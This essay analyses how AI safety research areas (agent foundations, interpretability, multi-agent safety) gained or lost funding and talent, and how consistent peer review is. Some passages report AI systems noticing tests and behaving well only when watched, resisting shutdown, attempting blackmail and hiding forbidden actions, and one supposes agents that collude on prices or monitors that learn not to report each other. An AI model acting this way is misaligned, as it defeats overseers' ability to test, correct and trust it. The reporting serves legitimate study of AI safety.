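Outsiders have had some trouble checking this. A reader told MATS that figures on the advisers' specialities gave little reason for trust without their names. MATS had kept the names private so that advisers could be frank, but later published ten of the twelve. They included Hobbhahn, the former trainee, and Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher who has mentored about 60 trainees. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored their ratings of themselves. MATS could also publish how much advisers disagreed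 about the same mentor, which would test their agreement directly without naming anyone.

### A study of the field's culture

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues at Princeton studied this system in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group of experts decides what counts as knowledge. The paper appeared in the journal First Monday, in a special issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors as saying that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

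*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that the group started with the FTX Future Fund when studying who does AI safety work. It also looked at 80,000 Hours, a careers site that lists jobs at AI companies and in government. Ahmed has interviewed people in the field too, and the group had a second project on how alignment researchers work.

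The First Monday paper covers four kinds of activity:

- **Forums and career advice**, where newcomers learn which problems the community takes seriously and where to apply.
- **Forecasting**, which puts dates and probabilities on dangers that have not happened.
- **Research**, much of which appears on the forums without peer review, so that others can build on it within days.
- **Prize competitions**, in which a sponsor pays for good work on a question it has set.

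According to the summary published by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that one community has formed from several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to people in the far future. The community's ways of recruiting and of producing knowledge reinforce each other, and its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to influence the debate about AI. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed adds the press to this list because donors also pay for journalists to work in major newsrooms.

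The description is convincing, and the MATS data fit it. But the study cannot show that forums and prizes caused anyone's beliefs, because it began with people a donor had already chosen to fund and had no comparison group of people who read the same forums and lost interest. Shared jargon and dependence on reputation are also common in fields that nobody accuses of following a funder's agenda, including most of mathematics.

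Some of what Ahmed told Overthink suggests that people's worries didn't always come from the community. Many people she met seemed to want a place to discuss these worries without stigma, so they probably had them before they found the community. She also recalled that people who had been sceptical on its fringes suddenly became concerned after ChatGPT appeared, which looks more like a reaction to a new system than to a career guide. Ahmed is openly critical of the field and calls ChatGPT's public release "a marketing stunt". Her criticism doesn't make the study wrong about how the community works, but readers should separate the study's account of the community's habits from her judgement of the community's claims.

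### Close ties and fast publication

Transformer, which is part of the funding network it describes, reports that METR, a non-profit that tests new models, began inside the Alignment Research Center. METR's staff include people from AI companies, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Berkeley researchers commonly have close friends, former colleagues or partners working down the hall or at the companies they are meant to scrutinise. People Transformer spoke to thought most of these researchers handled such conflicts in good faith.

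Newcomers gain a lot from being physically close to this group. Kidd told Haimes that people who work in the shared offices in Berkeley and London hear things that nobody publishes, sometimes because a frank opinion would look bad in print. He advised Americans who want a technical safety job to move to the San Francisco area. Haimes, who lives in Colorado, asked what happens to people the field recruits who cannot move. Kidd mentioned short visits and remote programmes but admitted that they don't offer the same benefits, so the cost of housing in Berkeley has some influence on who studies AI risk.

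Alignment researchers also keep to familiar company when they publish. Many post their results on the forum LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where people must win the trust of existing members to become full members. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they did not know how to write conference papers, or that they were too busy. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability then rediscover existing methods.

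The researchers defend all this by saying it saves time. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, by which time the companies may have released a better model. Peer review in machine learning also works poorly. Overworked reviewers hand the papers they are assigned to chatbots so often that ICML, a leading conference, has condemned the practice. Choosing acquaintances is also quicker. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, said that they don't need the vetting that strangers do.

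*aog's Shortform* argues that tight intellectual "scenes" help people develop ideas that would sound odd to outsiders. It describes several within AI risk, including one around LessWrong whose members want to stop or pause AI development and another around Redwood, METR and Anthropic whose members work on practical safety techniques. This fits Zollman's model, in which an unpopular option survives longer when groups are separate. That effect depends on the groups staying separate, and several of these share funders and offices.

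Transformer concludes that insularity concentrates research on a few topics, but comparing trainees with published papers gives some reason for doubt. In Silva and Oduro's count of peer-reviewed conference papers, 35% of safety papers were about interpretability and only 0.1% about control. At MATS, 23% of the 2024–25 trainees had interpretability mentors and 31% had mentors in oversight and control. The categories don't match exactly, since "oversight" includes work that Silva and Oduro would classify elsewhere. Still, trainees in the insular programme were spread more evenly across topics than papers at the open conferences, and their distribution was closer to what the specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues wanted.

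Peer review would still catch mistakes, which a good choice of topics cannot do. Forum readers can catch them too, but they are more likely to share the author's assumptions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers publish their materials and document their methods, so that outsiders can check results even when a small community produced them. That would take less time than waiting for a journal.

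### Complaints from inside

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the field had made. Eight said it was too insular, and four said that too many people deferred to a handful of leading thinkers. One of the 17, Daniel Filan, disliked how newcomers looked for the "community-approved way" of doing things. He later ran mentor selection at MATS, which gave him a chance to address the problem.

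McLean warns that the sample was not representative. He chose people partly for diversity of opinion and partly because he could find them. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was available, though several people criticised the institute. Not every subject came up in every interview, so the figure of eight out of 17 does not mean that the other nine disagreed.

The most common complaint, from nine people, was that the field relied too much on abstract arguments. Evan Hubinger, one of the first MATS mentors, defended the early theoretical work by saying that researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He thought the best work was empirical once such models existed. If he is right, the early emphasis was a sensible response to the available tools, and the field meets the responsiveness test because it changed when the tools did.

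*What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025), a forum post by guneyulasturker, who was planning a similar effort for the welfare of AI systems, also reported that many people thought the talent pipeline had become "over-optimized for researchers". Kidd largely agrees. He told Haimes that the field's most obvious missed opportunity was to train what he calls amplifiers, people who understand the research well enough to manage it, raise money for it or start organisations. Relatively few MATS alumni have taken such jobs. In autumn 2026, MATS opened its first track for founders and field-builders. Some of those trainees may later choose topics for the next generation of researchers, so the people who select the trainees could also influence what gets studied.

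Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced technology since the 1980s, argued in the comments on guneyulasturker's post that the field assumes capable AI must resemble an animal, with a single point of view and goals it pursues in the world. Animals are like that because evolution made them compete to survive and reproduce, and AI systems have no such history. Even the "rational agent" of economics and decision theory began as an idealised human. In his view, the field has mistaken a possibility for an inevitability, put its problems "in a dangerously narrow frame", and neglected other ways of organising intelligence that might be safer.

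If he is right, better reviewers wouldn't help, because they would all share the assumption. The MATS categories give his view some support. The agency track, which includes much of the programme's more speculative theory, is by definition about modelling "optimal agents" and how they interact.

The best argument for studying agents is that companies are building them. Seven of McLean's interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be much like existing language models, with additions that let it plan and act. Two of the seven thought researchers should concentrate on that possibility whether or not it was the most likely, because they could study it now. AI agents have since become ordinary commercial products, which supports the seven interviewees' expectation. But this doesn't justify having so few people study the alternatives, which might give companies something safer to build.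 Training programmes have made some room for these alternatives. The groups that took MATS trainees in summer 2026 included LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own.

### Would they have done the same work anyway?

Training programmes may persuade people to work on AI safety, or they may attract people who were already persuaded. Alumni figures would look much the same either way.

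There is plenty of evidence of selection. In its early years MATS looked for applicants who already knew the field and strongly wanted to reduce catastrophic risk. The programme no longer requires experience, but MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* notes that mentors still rate trainees on "mission alignment". References from AI safety organisations help an applicant more than any other kind. Richard Ngo, another of McLean's interviewees, said that one way the field seeks power is by favouring people who worry about AI risk in hiring and grantmaking. Kidd also said that MATS deliberately picks the people who will become research leaders soonest, even if others would gain more from the programme. This makes alumni careers a poor measure of what the programme did for them.

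When MATS asked its summer 2023 trainees what they might have done instead, allowing several answers, 50% said independent research, 46% said studying on their own and 41% said a job at a technology company. Many would probably have stayed near the field, while a large minority might have left for ordinary technology work. Kidd argues that it is fair to compare the trainees with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor takes them on. By that standard, the programme's main contribution may be the mentor. Of the same trainees, 61% credited their mentor with at least half of the programme's value.

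The evidence for steering is stronger once people are inside the field. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* counts applicants to the experimental streams of summer 2026, leaving out Nanda's, which had its own selection process:

| Research area | Streams | Applicants | Applicants whom mentors ranked | Ranked per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 | 5.1 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 | 5.5 |
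| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 | 4.5 |

Only about 600 people reached this stage through the experimental track, and some others joined them from other tracks, so many must have applied in two or three areas and been willing to work in any of them. Mentors in each area ranked about five people per stream, so the number of newcomers an area could attract depended mainly on how many streams it had. Talent also played some part, since interpretability mentors favoured applicants who were good at mathematics. But for a capable person who had applied in every area, the topic of that summer's work depended a good deal on which mentor accepted them.

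MATS could find out whether the topic lasts. It could also measure how many people it brings into the field by following applicants who nearly got in. It made about 120 offers in summer 2026 and put 63 other applicants on a waiting list. Suppose 75% of the first group and 60% of the second were doing safety work three years later. The programme would then account for at most about 15 of those 75 percentage points, and less if the people it admitted were stronger to begin with. With groups this small, a 15-point gap would be only about twice its standard error, so MATS would need several cohorts for a firm answer.

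The comparison is fairer than it may seem because selection is noisy. In three earlier cohorts, information from MATS applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. These figures are somewhat underestimated because mentors rated only the people who were admitted. A standard coding test helped predict who got in but not who did well. This is a weakness in the test, but it also means that applicants just above and just below the admission line may be much alike.

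MATS could measure how much it steers people between topics by comparing applicants who had the same first-choice stream but were placed in different ones. If their later papers and jobs match the stream they were placed in, the programme is steering them. If they return to their first choice within a year or two, the choice of mentors matters much less than the cohort figures suggest. Other programmes may make it easier to return, since Kidd sends them the names of at least a hundred good mentors for whom MATS had no room.

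## How agent foundations, mechanistic interpretability and multi-agent safety gained or lost support

Before a newcomer chooses a mentor, other people have decided which research areas have mentors. Donors paid for agent foundations, AI companies started mechanistic interpretability, and for years hardly anyone paid for multi-agent safety. The histories of these areas can help show whether support followed evidence of progress or came before it.

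### Agent foundations and the review of 2016

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For more than a decade its staff mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of superintelligent machines. In 2013 they turned to mathematics, hoping to work out how an idealised agent would reason reliably before anyone built a powerful one.

Much of this work concerned logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner sees every consequence of what it knows, so it must assign a probability of either 0 or 1 to the trillionth digit of pi being 7. A machine that has not calculated the digit should give about 10% and revise that as it computes. MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, treats such probabilities as market prices, so at 10% a trader can pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7. The machine's probabilities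 count as good if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. MIRI's researchers proved that a program can meet this standard, although theirs is far too slow to use.

MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, slightly more than it raised. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving it about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff found the mathematics hard to judge, so they asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, preferably by newer staff. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed four of the papers, two advisers per paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI still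 wanted to keep confidential, so only Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme.

Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Overall, the advisers thought an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might have produced the same amount in one to three years. One exception was a paper on programs that prove things about themselves, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers agreed most strongly that the research was unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Ten years later, that looks like a good reason to doubt the research, because all of today's leading systems are built with deep learning.

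The reviewers' verdict on quality is weaker evidence than their verdict on relevance. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its researchers. If, for example, hurried reviewers dismiss bad theory 90% of the time and good theory 70% of the time, a funder who began with even odds that the work was good should lower its estimate only to 44% after a dismissal. MIRI's prediction is not itself evidence that the work was good, because a group with nothing to show would have predicted the same.

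Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. According to MIRI (2016), this was its largest grant to date, though it had once received a bigger donation. Open Philanthropy doubted the research but gave many reasons for funding it. Its staff might have misjudged the work, few other people were studying the problem, and an unusual approach added variety to the field. MIRI had also been writing since 2001 about how to give machines the right values, and had inspired people who were now doing useful research elsewhere. Another reason, closer to taste, was that MIRI shared the funder's values, particularly its commitment to effective altruism.

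Staff at Open Philanthropy thought someone could argue for a grant of anywhere from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and they chose the amount that best signalled their attitude. Funders rarely admit so openly that another careful person with the same reviews might have given three times as much or refused.

Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years, but gave it a much bigger grant after one. The new grant was $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017), or $1.25 million a year, not far below the sum Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016. The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction, by a machine learning researcher with an excellent reputation and an interest in safety. On balance, the advisers were still sceptical. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so its staff worried less that a large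 one would look like a special endorsement.

It can be reasonable to give one enthusiast that much weight. If a review raises the chance that a line of research is extremely valuable from 1% to 4%, the research's expected value quadruples, even though it will still probably come to little. A funder that averaged its reviewers' scores would never back such a project. But a funder that keeps looking for an enthusiast will eventually find one. If one in ten excellent researchers would love any given theory, asking ten of them gives a 65% chance of at least one glowing review. In this case, the funder had some evidence before it gave the money, but the evidence was thin.

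Later increases had even less to do with new evidence about the mathematics. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million over two years, on the advice of a committee for supporting effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's view of the basic arguments for and against had changed little. In 2020 it announced another $7.7 million over two years, part of it from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo. Its yearly support had grown nearly eightfold since 2016, while its published opinion of agent foundations had barely improved. But these grants supported MIRI as a whole, including newer research that MIRI mostly kept private.

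MIRI gave up on much of this work. Its leaders wrote in late 2020 that the research directions begun in 2017 had largely failed. By early 2024 they had put policy and public communication ahead of research, because they thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

Theory has richer supporters in 2026 than in 2016. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is about eleven times the size of those four MIRI grants combined, though only part of it is for theory. Agent foundations in MIRI's sense survives on a much smaller scale, supported partly by donors to training programmes such as MATS.

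### How interpretability became popular

Two of the advisers in the 2016 review, Olah and Amodei, later had a large influence on interpretability. Olah pioneered the mechanistic approach at Google and then at OpenAI. In 2021 he and Amodei helped to found Anthropic, which made mechanistic interpretability one of its main lines of safety research. A handful of people therefore influenced how much support both agent foundations and interpretability received. This is no sign that Olah and Amodei were biased against MIRI in 2016, when Anthropic did not exist and few other people could have done the reviews.

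At first the companies paid for interpretability through salaries, so its early growth didn't depend on persuading a grantmaker. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MATS, several non-profit organisations and universities including Harvard, MIT and Tel Aviv.

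Dan Hendrycks called this surge "misguided" and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. His claim about the leaders is plausible. Anthropic gave the subject jobs, prestige and a steady supply of striking results, and its leaders chose to do so before anyone knew how much the method could explain. His claim about grantmakers fits the dates less well. Open Philanthropy's funding for technical work other than evaluations fell by about 80% between 2022 and 2024. Yet Silva and Oduro counted more than 400 conference papers on understanding models in 2025, compared with 160 safety papers on all topics in 2023. Grants from earlier years may still have been paying for some of that work, but by then the area could clearly grow without the largest funder's enthusiasm.

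Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, gave a less conspiratorial explanation in a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." They say demand from students pushed some professors of language processing towards mechanistic interpretability. A professor can follow fashion by renaming a project to attract good students, without anyone funding the change.

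Hendrycks has an interest in this argument too, because he helped develop a rival approach that reads and adjusts broad patterns of activity in a model without tracing its individual parts. Still, later experiments supported him on one important point.

### Why two company teams changed course

The most popular tool in mechanistic interpretability was the sparse autoencoder. A language model turns whatever it is processing into long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to approximate each list, *x*, by adding up a few patterns from a large dictionary:

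x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each *d* is a pattern and each *f*, which cannot be negative, gives its strength. In the standard version, training minimises

(squared error of the approximation) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The second term pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. Researchers hoped that each pattern would match a recognisable concept, so that they could read a model's activity as a short list of concepts.

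Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this method. For the first half of the year they mostly tried to get a more accurate approximation from fewer patterns. Nobody knew how much a given improvement in accuracy mattered. Nanda (2025) wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he did not think he had learned much in those months.

The team learned more when they tried the method on practical tasks. A detector built from a few readable patterns generally handled unfamiliar data no better than an ordinary one, though the team had expected it to. Attempts to make models forget specific knowledge also went badly. Simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, but the method did well when they didn't know what they were looking for. It helped them find that models have an internal signal for whether they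 know facts about a person or thing.

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same point on a real product. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at noticing tests and behaving well in them. The researchers recorded its activations on a prompt that described a test and on one that described a real user, and took the difference:

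v = (activations for "test") − (activations for "real user").

Subtracting this "steering vector" from the model's activity made it less aware of being tested, and the misaligned behaviour reappeared about 8% of the time. Years of work on sparse autoencoders had not produced a better method for this task than subtracting one vector derived from a single pair of prompts. Steering vectors are similar to the methods Hendrycks had recommended.

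Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of November 2025, announced that its interpretability team no longer aimed for a complete account of how a network works. The team would instead choose safety problems where its skills gave it an advantage, start with the simplest method and check its progress on tasks with measurable results. It still saw the old goal as one bet among several, but argued that an additional researcher would do more good elsewhere. This would not justify closing every laboratory that still pursues the old goal, because the argument is only about where extra work helps most.

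Here disappointing results came before the withdrawal, as the responsiveness test requires. The response was slow, though. The team said it would have been hard to reach any confident conclusion about sparse autoencoders without practical tasks, and for a while it had worked without such tasks. Others had acted sooner. MATS had set out to reduce interpretability's share of its places in 2024, and Open Philanthropy gave most work on models' internals no star in February 2025.

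Anthropic's interpretability team followed on 3 December, when Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gave more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had long tried to explain networks fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This had proved difficult, but many of the reasons Lindsey gave for the change concerned new needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so monitoring only what a model writes may miss more. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and researchers needed to find out why.

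The two teams' agreement is good evidence, but their judgments weren't fully independent. Google DeepMind's main example was a project by Lindsey's team, and researchers move between the companies and read each other's work. Both employers also have commercial reasons to prefer research that can explain incidents in the near future over research that might explain a whole network in ten years. The disappointing tests gave the teams a reason to abandon the old goal, and their employers' interests may have influenced what replaced it.

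### What defenders can point to

Interpretability researchers found things in models that few people had expected, including signs that a model plans ahead without showing it in its output. They have also investigated why models resisted being shut down or tried blackmail in tests. Google DeepMind's team regards these as real successes, achieved with a very incomplete understanding. In a companion post, Google DeepMind recommended probes, simple detectors that reuse a model's own calculations. They need so little extra computation that a company can run them on every conversation and save expensive checks for the ones the probes flag.

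The best recent evidence for the defenders came from Anthropic in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a language model together. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activations. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped its auditors find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. AI agents that used the tool were also better than agents without it at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

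The training does not ensure that the descriptions are true in a sense a human reader would accept. The researchers acknowledge this and checked their main findings with other methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that the tool can describe thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. It also argues more broadly that judging interpretability by performance on practical tasks will gradually eliminate work that aims at understanding. This is a real drawback of the new approach, because a project that needs five years to beat a simple detector will look like a failure for the first four.

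Mechanistic interpretability still has support. In late 2026, OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with the interpretability company Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Support has shifted from the goal of complete understanding to tools that companies can use now.

It is harder to say whether the earlier enthusiasm was a mistake. Google DeepMind's team argues that people trained in interpretability were the right ones to fix the Sonnet tests, even though the fix involved little understanding of the model. On that view, interpretability produced useful experts but did not achieve its original goal. Alternatively, a smaller group might have found the same simple methods, and the others could have worked on control or evaluations.

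### Whether jobs and grants punish ambition

In May 2026 the interpretability researcher Dan Braun started an argument on LessWrong by writing that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition" (Braun 2026, *Dan Braun's Shortform*). He wished that the median AI safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems. He also wanted to honour people who had taken such risks and failed, even if others could see at the time that the work was going nowhere, as long as it was unlikely to do harm.

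Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that he would rather praise ambitious work that had looked worthwhile in advance, such as the Alignment Research Center's theoretical research. He thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been "pretty bad" for AI safety because its researchers could have done more useful work instead. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse, and wished people had either adopted the pragmatic attitude earlier or been more careful about claiming progress. Shlegeris knows the area firsthand, since Redwood worked on it before turning to control, but he also leads one of the best-funded groups in a competing area.

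They are partly talking about different people. Suppose a safe project has a 60% chance of producing something worth 5 units, and an ambitious one has a 5% chance of producing something worth 100. The ambitious project is worth more on average, 5 units against 3. But a junior researcher who needs one success to get a job is twelve times as likely to succeed with the safe project. A funder who supports 20 independent ambitious projects, each run by a different researcher, has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, but each researcher still has a 95% chance of failing. Braun's complaint therefore makes sense even if every funder likes ambition, unless funders and employers also reward good attempts that fail.

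Shlegeris objects to the 5% estimate. If the true chance is 1%, the ambitious project is worth 1 unit, and the safe one is better for everybody. People excited about a grand goal have trouble telling 1% from 5%. Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders is a fair example, because the team's numbers improved for months while the team couldn't tell from them whether the larger goal was any closer.

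The grants do not show that funders generally avoid ambitious work. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI for years because the research had a small chance of being extremely valuable, and its successor made its largest safety grant to a group with a strong interest in theory. But both organisations had established leaders, so the grants provide little evidence about the prospects of an unknown young researcher with an unusual idea, or of the median researcher Braun was writing about.

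Braun later agreed that narrow research is valuable, especially for beginners, and admitted that he did not know the current grantmakers well. He said he did know, however, that funders ask leading interpretability researchers about proposals far less often than those researchers could manage. If so, that is evidence against the idea that an inner circle of interpretability experts directs the grants. It also suggests that funders could improve their decisions by consulting a second or third specialist, which would cost very little compared with most grants.

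### Multi-agent safety waits for its subject to arrive

Testing one AI system at a time cannot rule out harm from several systems together. Someone who wants AI to write a cyberattack might split the job into ten harmless-looking pieces and give each to a different agent. Each agent could pass its own safety test, and each company could truthfully say that its product had refused all harmful requests.

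Agents can also do damage while obeying their owners. Suppose two shops let AI agents set their prices. If both charge a high price, each earns $100 a day, and if both charge a low price, each earns $70. An agent that undercuts the other earns $130 that day, but the other then keeps its price low from the next day on. Let δ be the value of tomorrow's dollar compared with today's. Keeping prices high pays best when

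100 + 100δ + 100δ² + … ≥ 130 + 70δ + 70δ² + …,

which is true whenever δ is at least 0.5. Since a dollar tomorrow is worth almost as much as a dollar today, two agents that have learned to maximise profit may settle on high prices, though nobody told them to collude and they never exchanged a message. A tester who examined either agent alone would find nothing wrong with it. The same mathematics applies to more dangerous dealings, such as two monitoring systems that learn not to report each other.

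Researchers were making such arguments well before language models could act as agents. Some at Google DeepMind built the Melting Pot tests, and in 2021 the Cooperative AI Foundation began with a $15 million commitment from one donor, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. But Silva and Oduro counted only 19 papers on multi-agent safety from 2020 to 2025. Specialists had rated the subject highly in a survey by O'Brien and colleagues.

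In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences (the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt), the British government's research agency ARIA and other funders announced a $10 million call for research on multi-agent safety. Companies had begun to sell agents that browse, buy and write code, so systems from different companies were increasingly likely to interact. This is enough to explain the timing without any new theoretical argument. The break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known incident of the year, happened a month after the announcement, so it cannot have prompted the call.

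Waiting to work on multi-agent safety may have been sensible. Before about 2024, most experiments had to use simple agents in toy games, and nobody could be sure that the lessons would apply to language models that negotiate in English. Evan Hubinger defended early alignment theory on the grounds that researchers had no capable models to experiment on, and the same argument can be used to defend doing little here. But a field needs trained people and good tests when the systems arrive, and both take years to produce. Very small grants would have kept more groups going, so the argument for waiting explains a modest budget better than it explains 19 papers in six years.

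The call only partly fits the prediction by Delaney and colleagues that the area might need money from outside the companies. Most of the named funders are outsiders, but Google DeepMind is one of the companies. A company whose agents must deal with other companies' agents has a growing interest in the problem, even when blame for an accident would be hard to assign.

O'Brien and colleagues happened to ask their experts about the same sum, $10 million, spread over two years. But the experts rated several parts of multi-agent safety separately, so one shared call provides less money than they had in mind. The $10 million is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and related work in 2026. Still, by about 2028 it should be possible to see whether the money produced the kind of progress the experts expected.

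### What three chosen cases can establish

Funding can rise even when evaluators don't become more impressed with the research. MIRI's grants grew while most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained doubtful. A fashionable area can also lose support, as when leading interpretability teams gave up their central ambition after their favourite method performed badly on practical tasks.

These three areas cannot show how common either pattern is. This section covers them because people argue about them, and areas that grew or died without dispute may have followed the evidence more closely. The worst cases of neglect are also missing, because an idea that never got a first grant has no reviews or papers, and usually no name. Even if the three areas had been picked at random and two had changed course because of evidence, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all areas that do so would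 be about 9% to 99%.

Hindsight also distorts the judgement. Agent foundations looks like a poor investment in 2026 partly because deep learning advanced so quickly, and Open Philanthropy could not have been certain in 2016 that it would. If sparse autoencoders had made models fully readable, people would now praise Anthropic's leaders for backing them early, even though the evidence available when they decided would have been the same.

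A fairer study would start with a complete list of research areas, including those that nobody ends up arguing about, and follow each one forwards. O'Brien and colleagues' list of 105 areas would be suitable, because experts scored many of them in early 2025, before anyone knew the results. Researchers could record each area's funding, papers and practical successes every year, then check whether money moved towards the areas that experts had rated highly, those that later produced results, or those that already had the most people.

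## Experiments on whether reviewers agree and how attention spreads

Researchers have given two groups of judges the same work, and let separate audiences choose from the same songs, to see whether the results match. No one can go back to 2016 and run such a test by sending MIRI's papers to different reviewers. Few of the experiments concern AI safety, but they show how far skilled judges normally agree and how much a lucky start can matter.

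### The same papers, judged twice

In 2014, the chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of submissions to two committees that worked separately, as they describe in Cortes and Lawrence (2021), *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The 2021 chairs repeated the test on a larger scale and published the results in Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* In 2021, neither of a paper's two committees knew about the other.

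| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |

(The 580 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews.)

These figures show how much of the programme would change if the conference reran its reviews. In 2021 one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, which makes 401 acceptances. In 203 of those cases the other committee turned the paper down:

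203 / 401 = 50.6%.

The same calculation for 2014 gives 43/87, or 49%. The 2021 conference accepted 2,334 papers, so a rerun would have replaced roughly 1,180 of them. Committees that accepted the same proportion at random would have rejected 77% of each other's choices. The actual rate of disagreement was only about a third lower.

The experiment may slightly exaggerate the disagreement. Authors had to respond to two sets of reviews, and some told the chairs they would respond only to the more favourable set. For 50 papers, the authors commented only on the copy with the higher score. The review process was no less consistent than in 2014, even though submissions had grown more than fivefold and many researchers had complained that consistency had declined.

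### Close calls and real disputes

Two very different conferences could have produced the 2021 totals. In one, both committees reject the same 478 papers as hopeless and decide each of the other 404 by coin toss. On average, they would both accept 101 papers, split on 202 and both reject 579, which is almost exactly what happened. In the other, papers range smoothly from bad to excellent, and each committee judges their quality with some error. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. If scores follow a bell curve, that correlation alone means that each committee would reject about half of the papers the other accepts.

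The difference matters for the agreement test. In the coin-tossing conference, an excellent paper is no more likely to be accepted than a passable one. In the other, both committees usually accept the very best papers, and most disagreements are about papers near the cut-off, where little is lost by choosing either. Such disagreement is unavoidable whenever there are more decent candidates than places.

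The committees' notes suggest many splits were close calls. Senior reviewers had marked some papers as ones that could move up or down. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting splits of that kind, the share of papers with conflicting decisions fell from 23% to 16%. They also asked the senior reviewers about the splits and got answers on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7% thought the other committee was right. For 24 papers, however, everyone on one committee voted to accept and everyone on the other voted to reject.

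The committees did not agree more when they were more selective. One picked 29 of the papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were picked by both. The chairs point out that these choices also depend on taste, such as whether a paper will interest a wide audience. When a grantmaker picks out one group for a very large grant, the choice is more like picking papers for special presentations than like an ordinary acceptance.

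Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a score is personal. They treated each score as a sum:

score = quality all reviewers see + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper.

The first and last parts varied by nearly the same amount (variances of 1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the variation left after correcting for leniency came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

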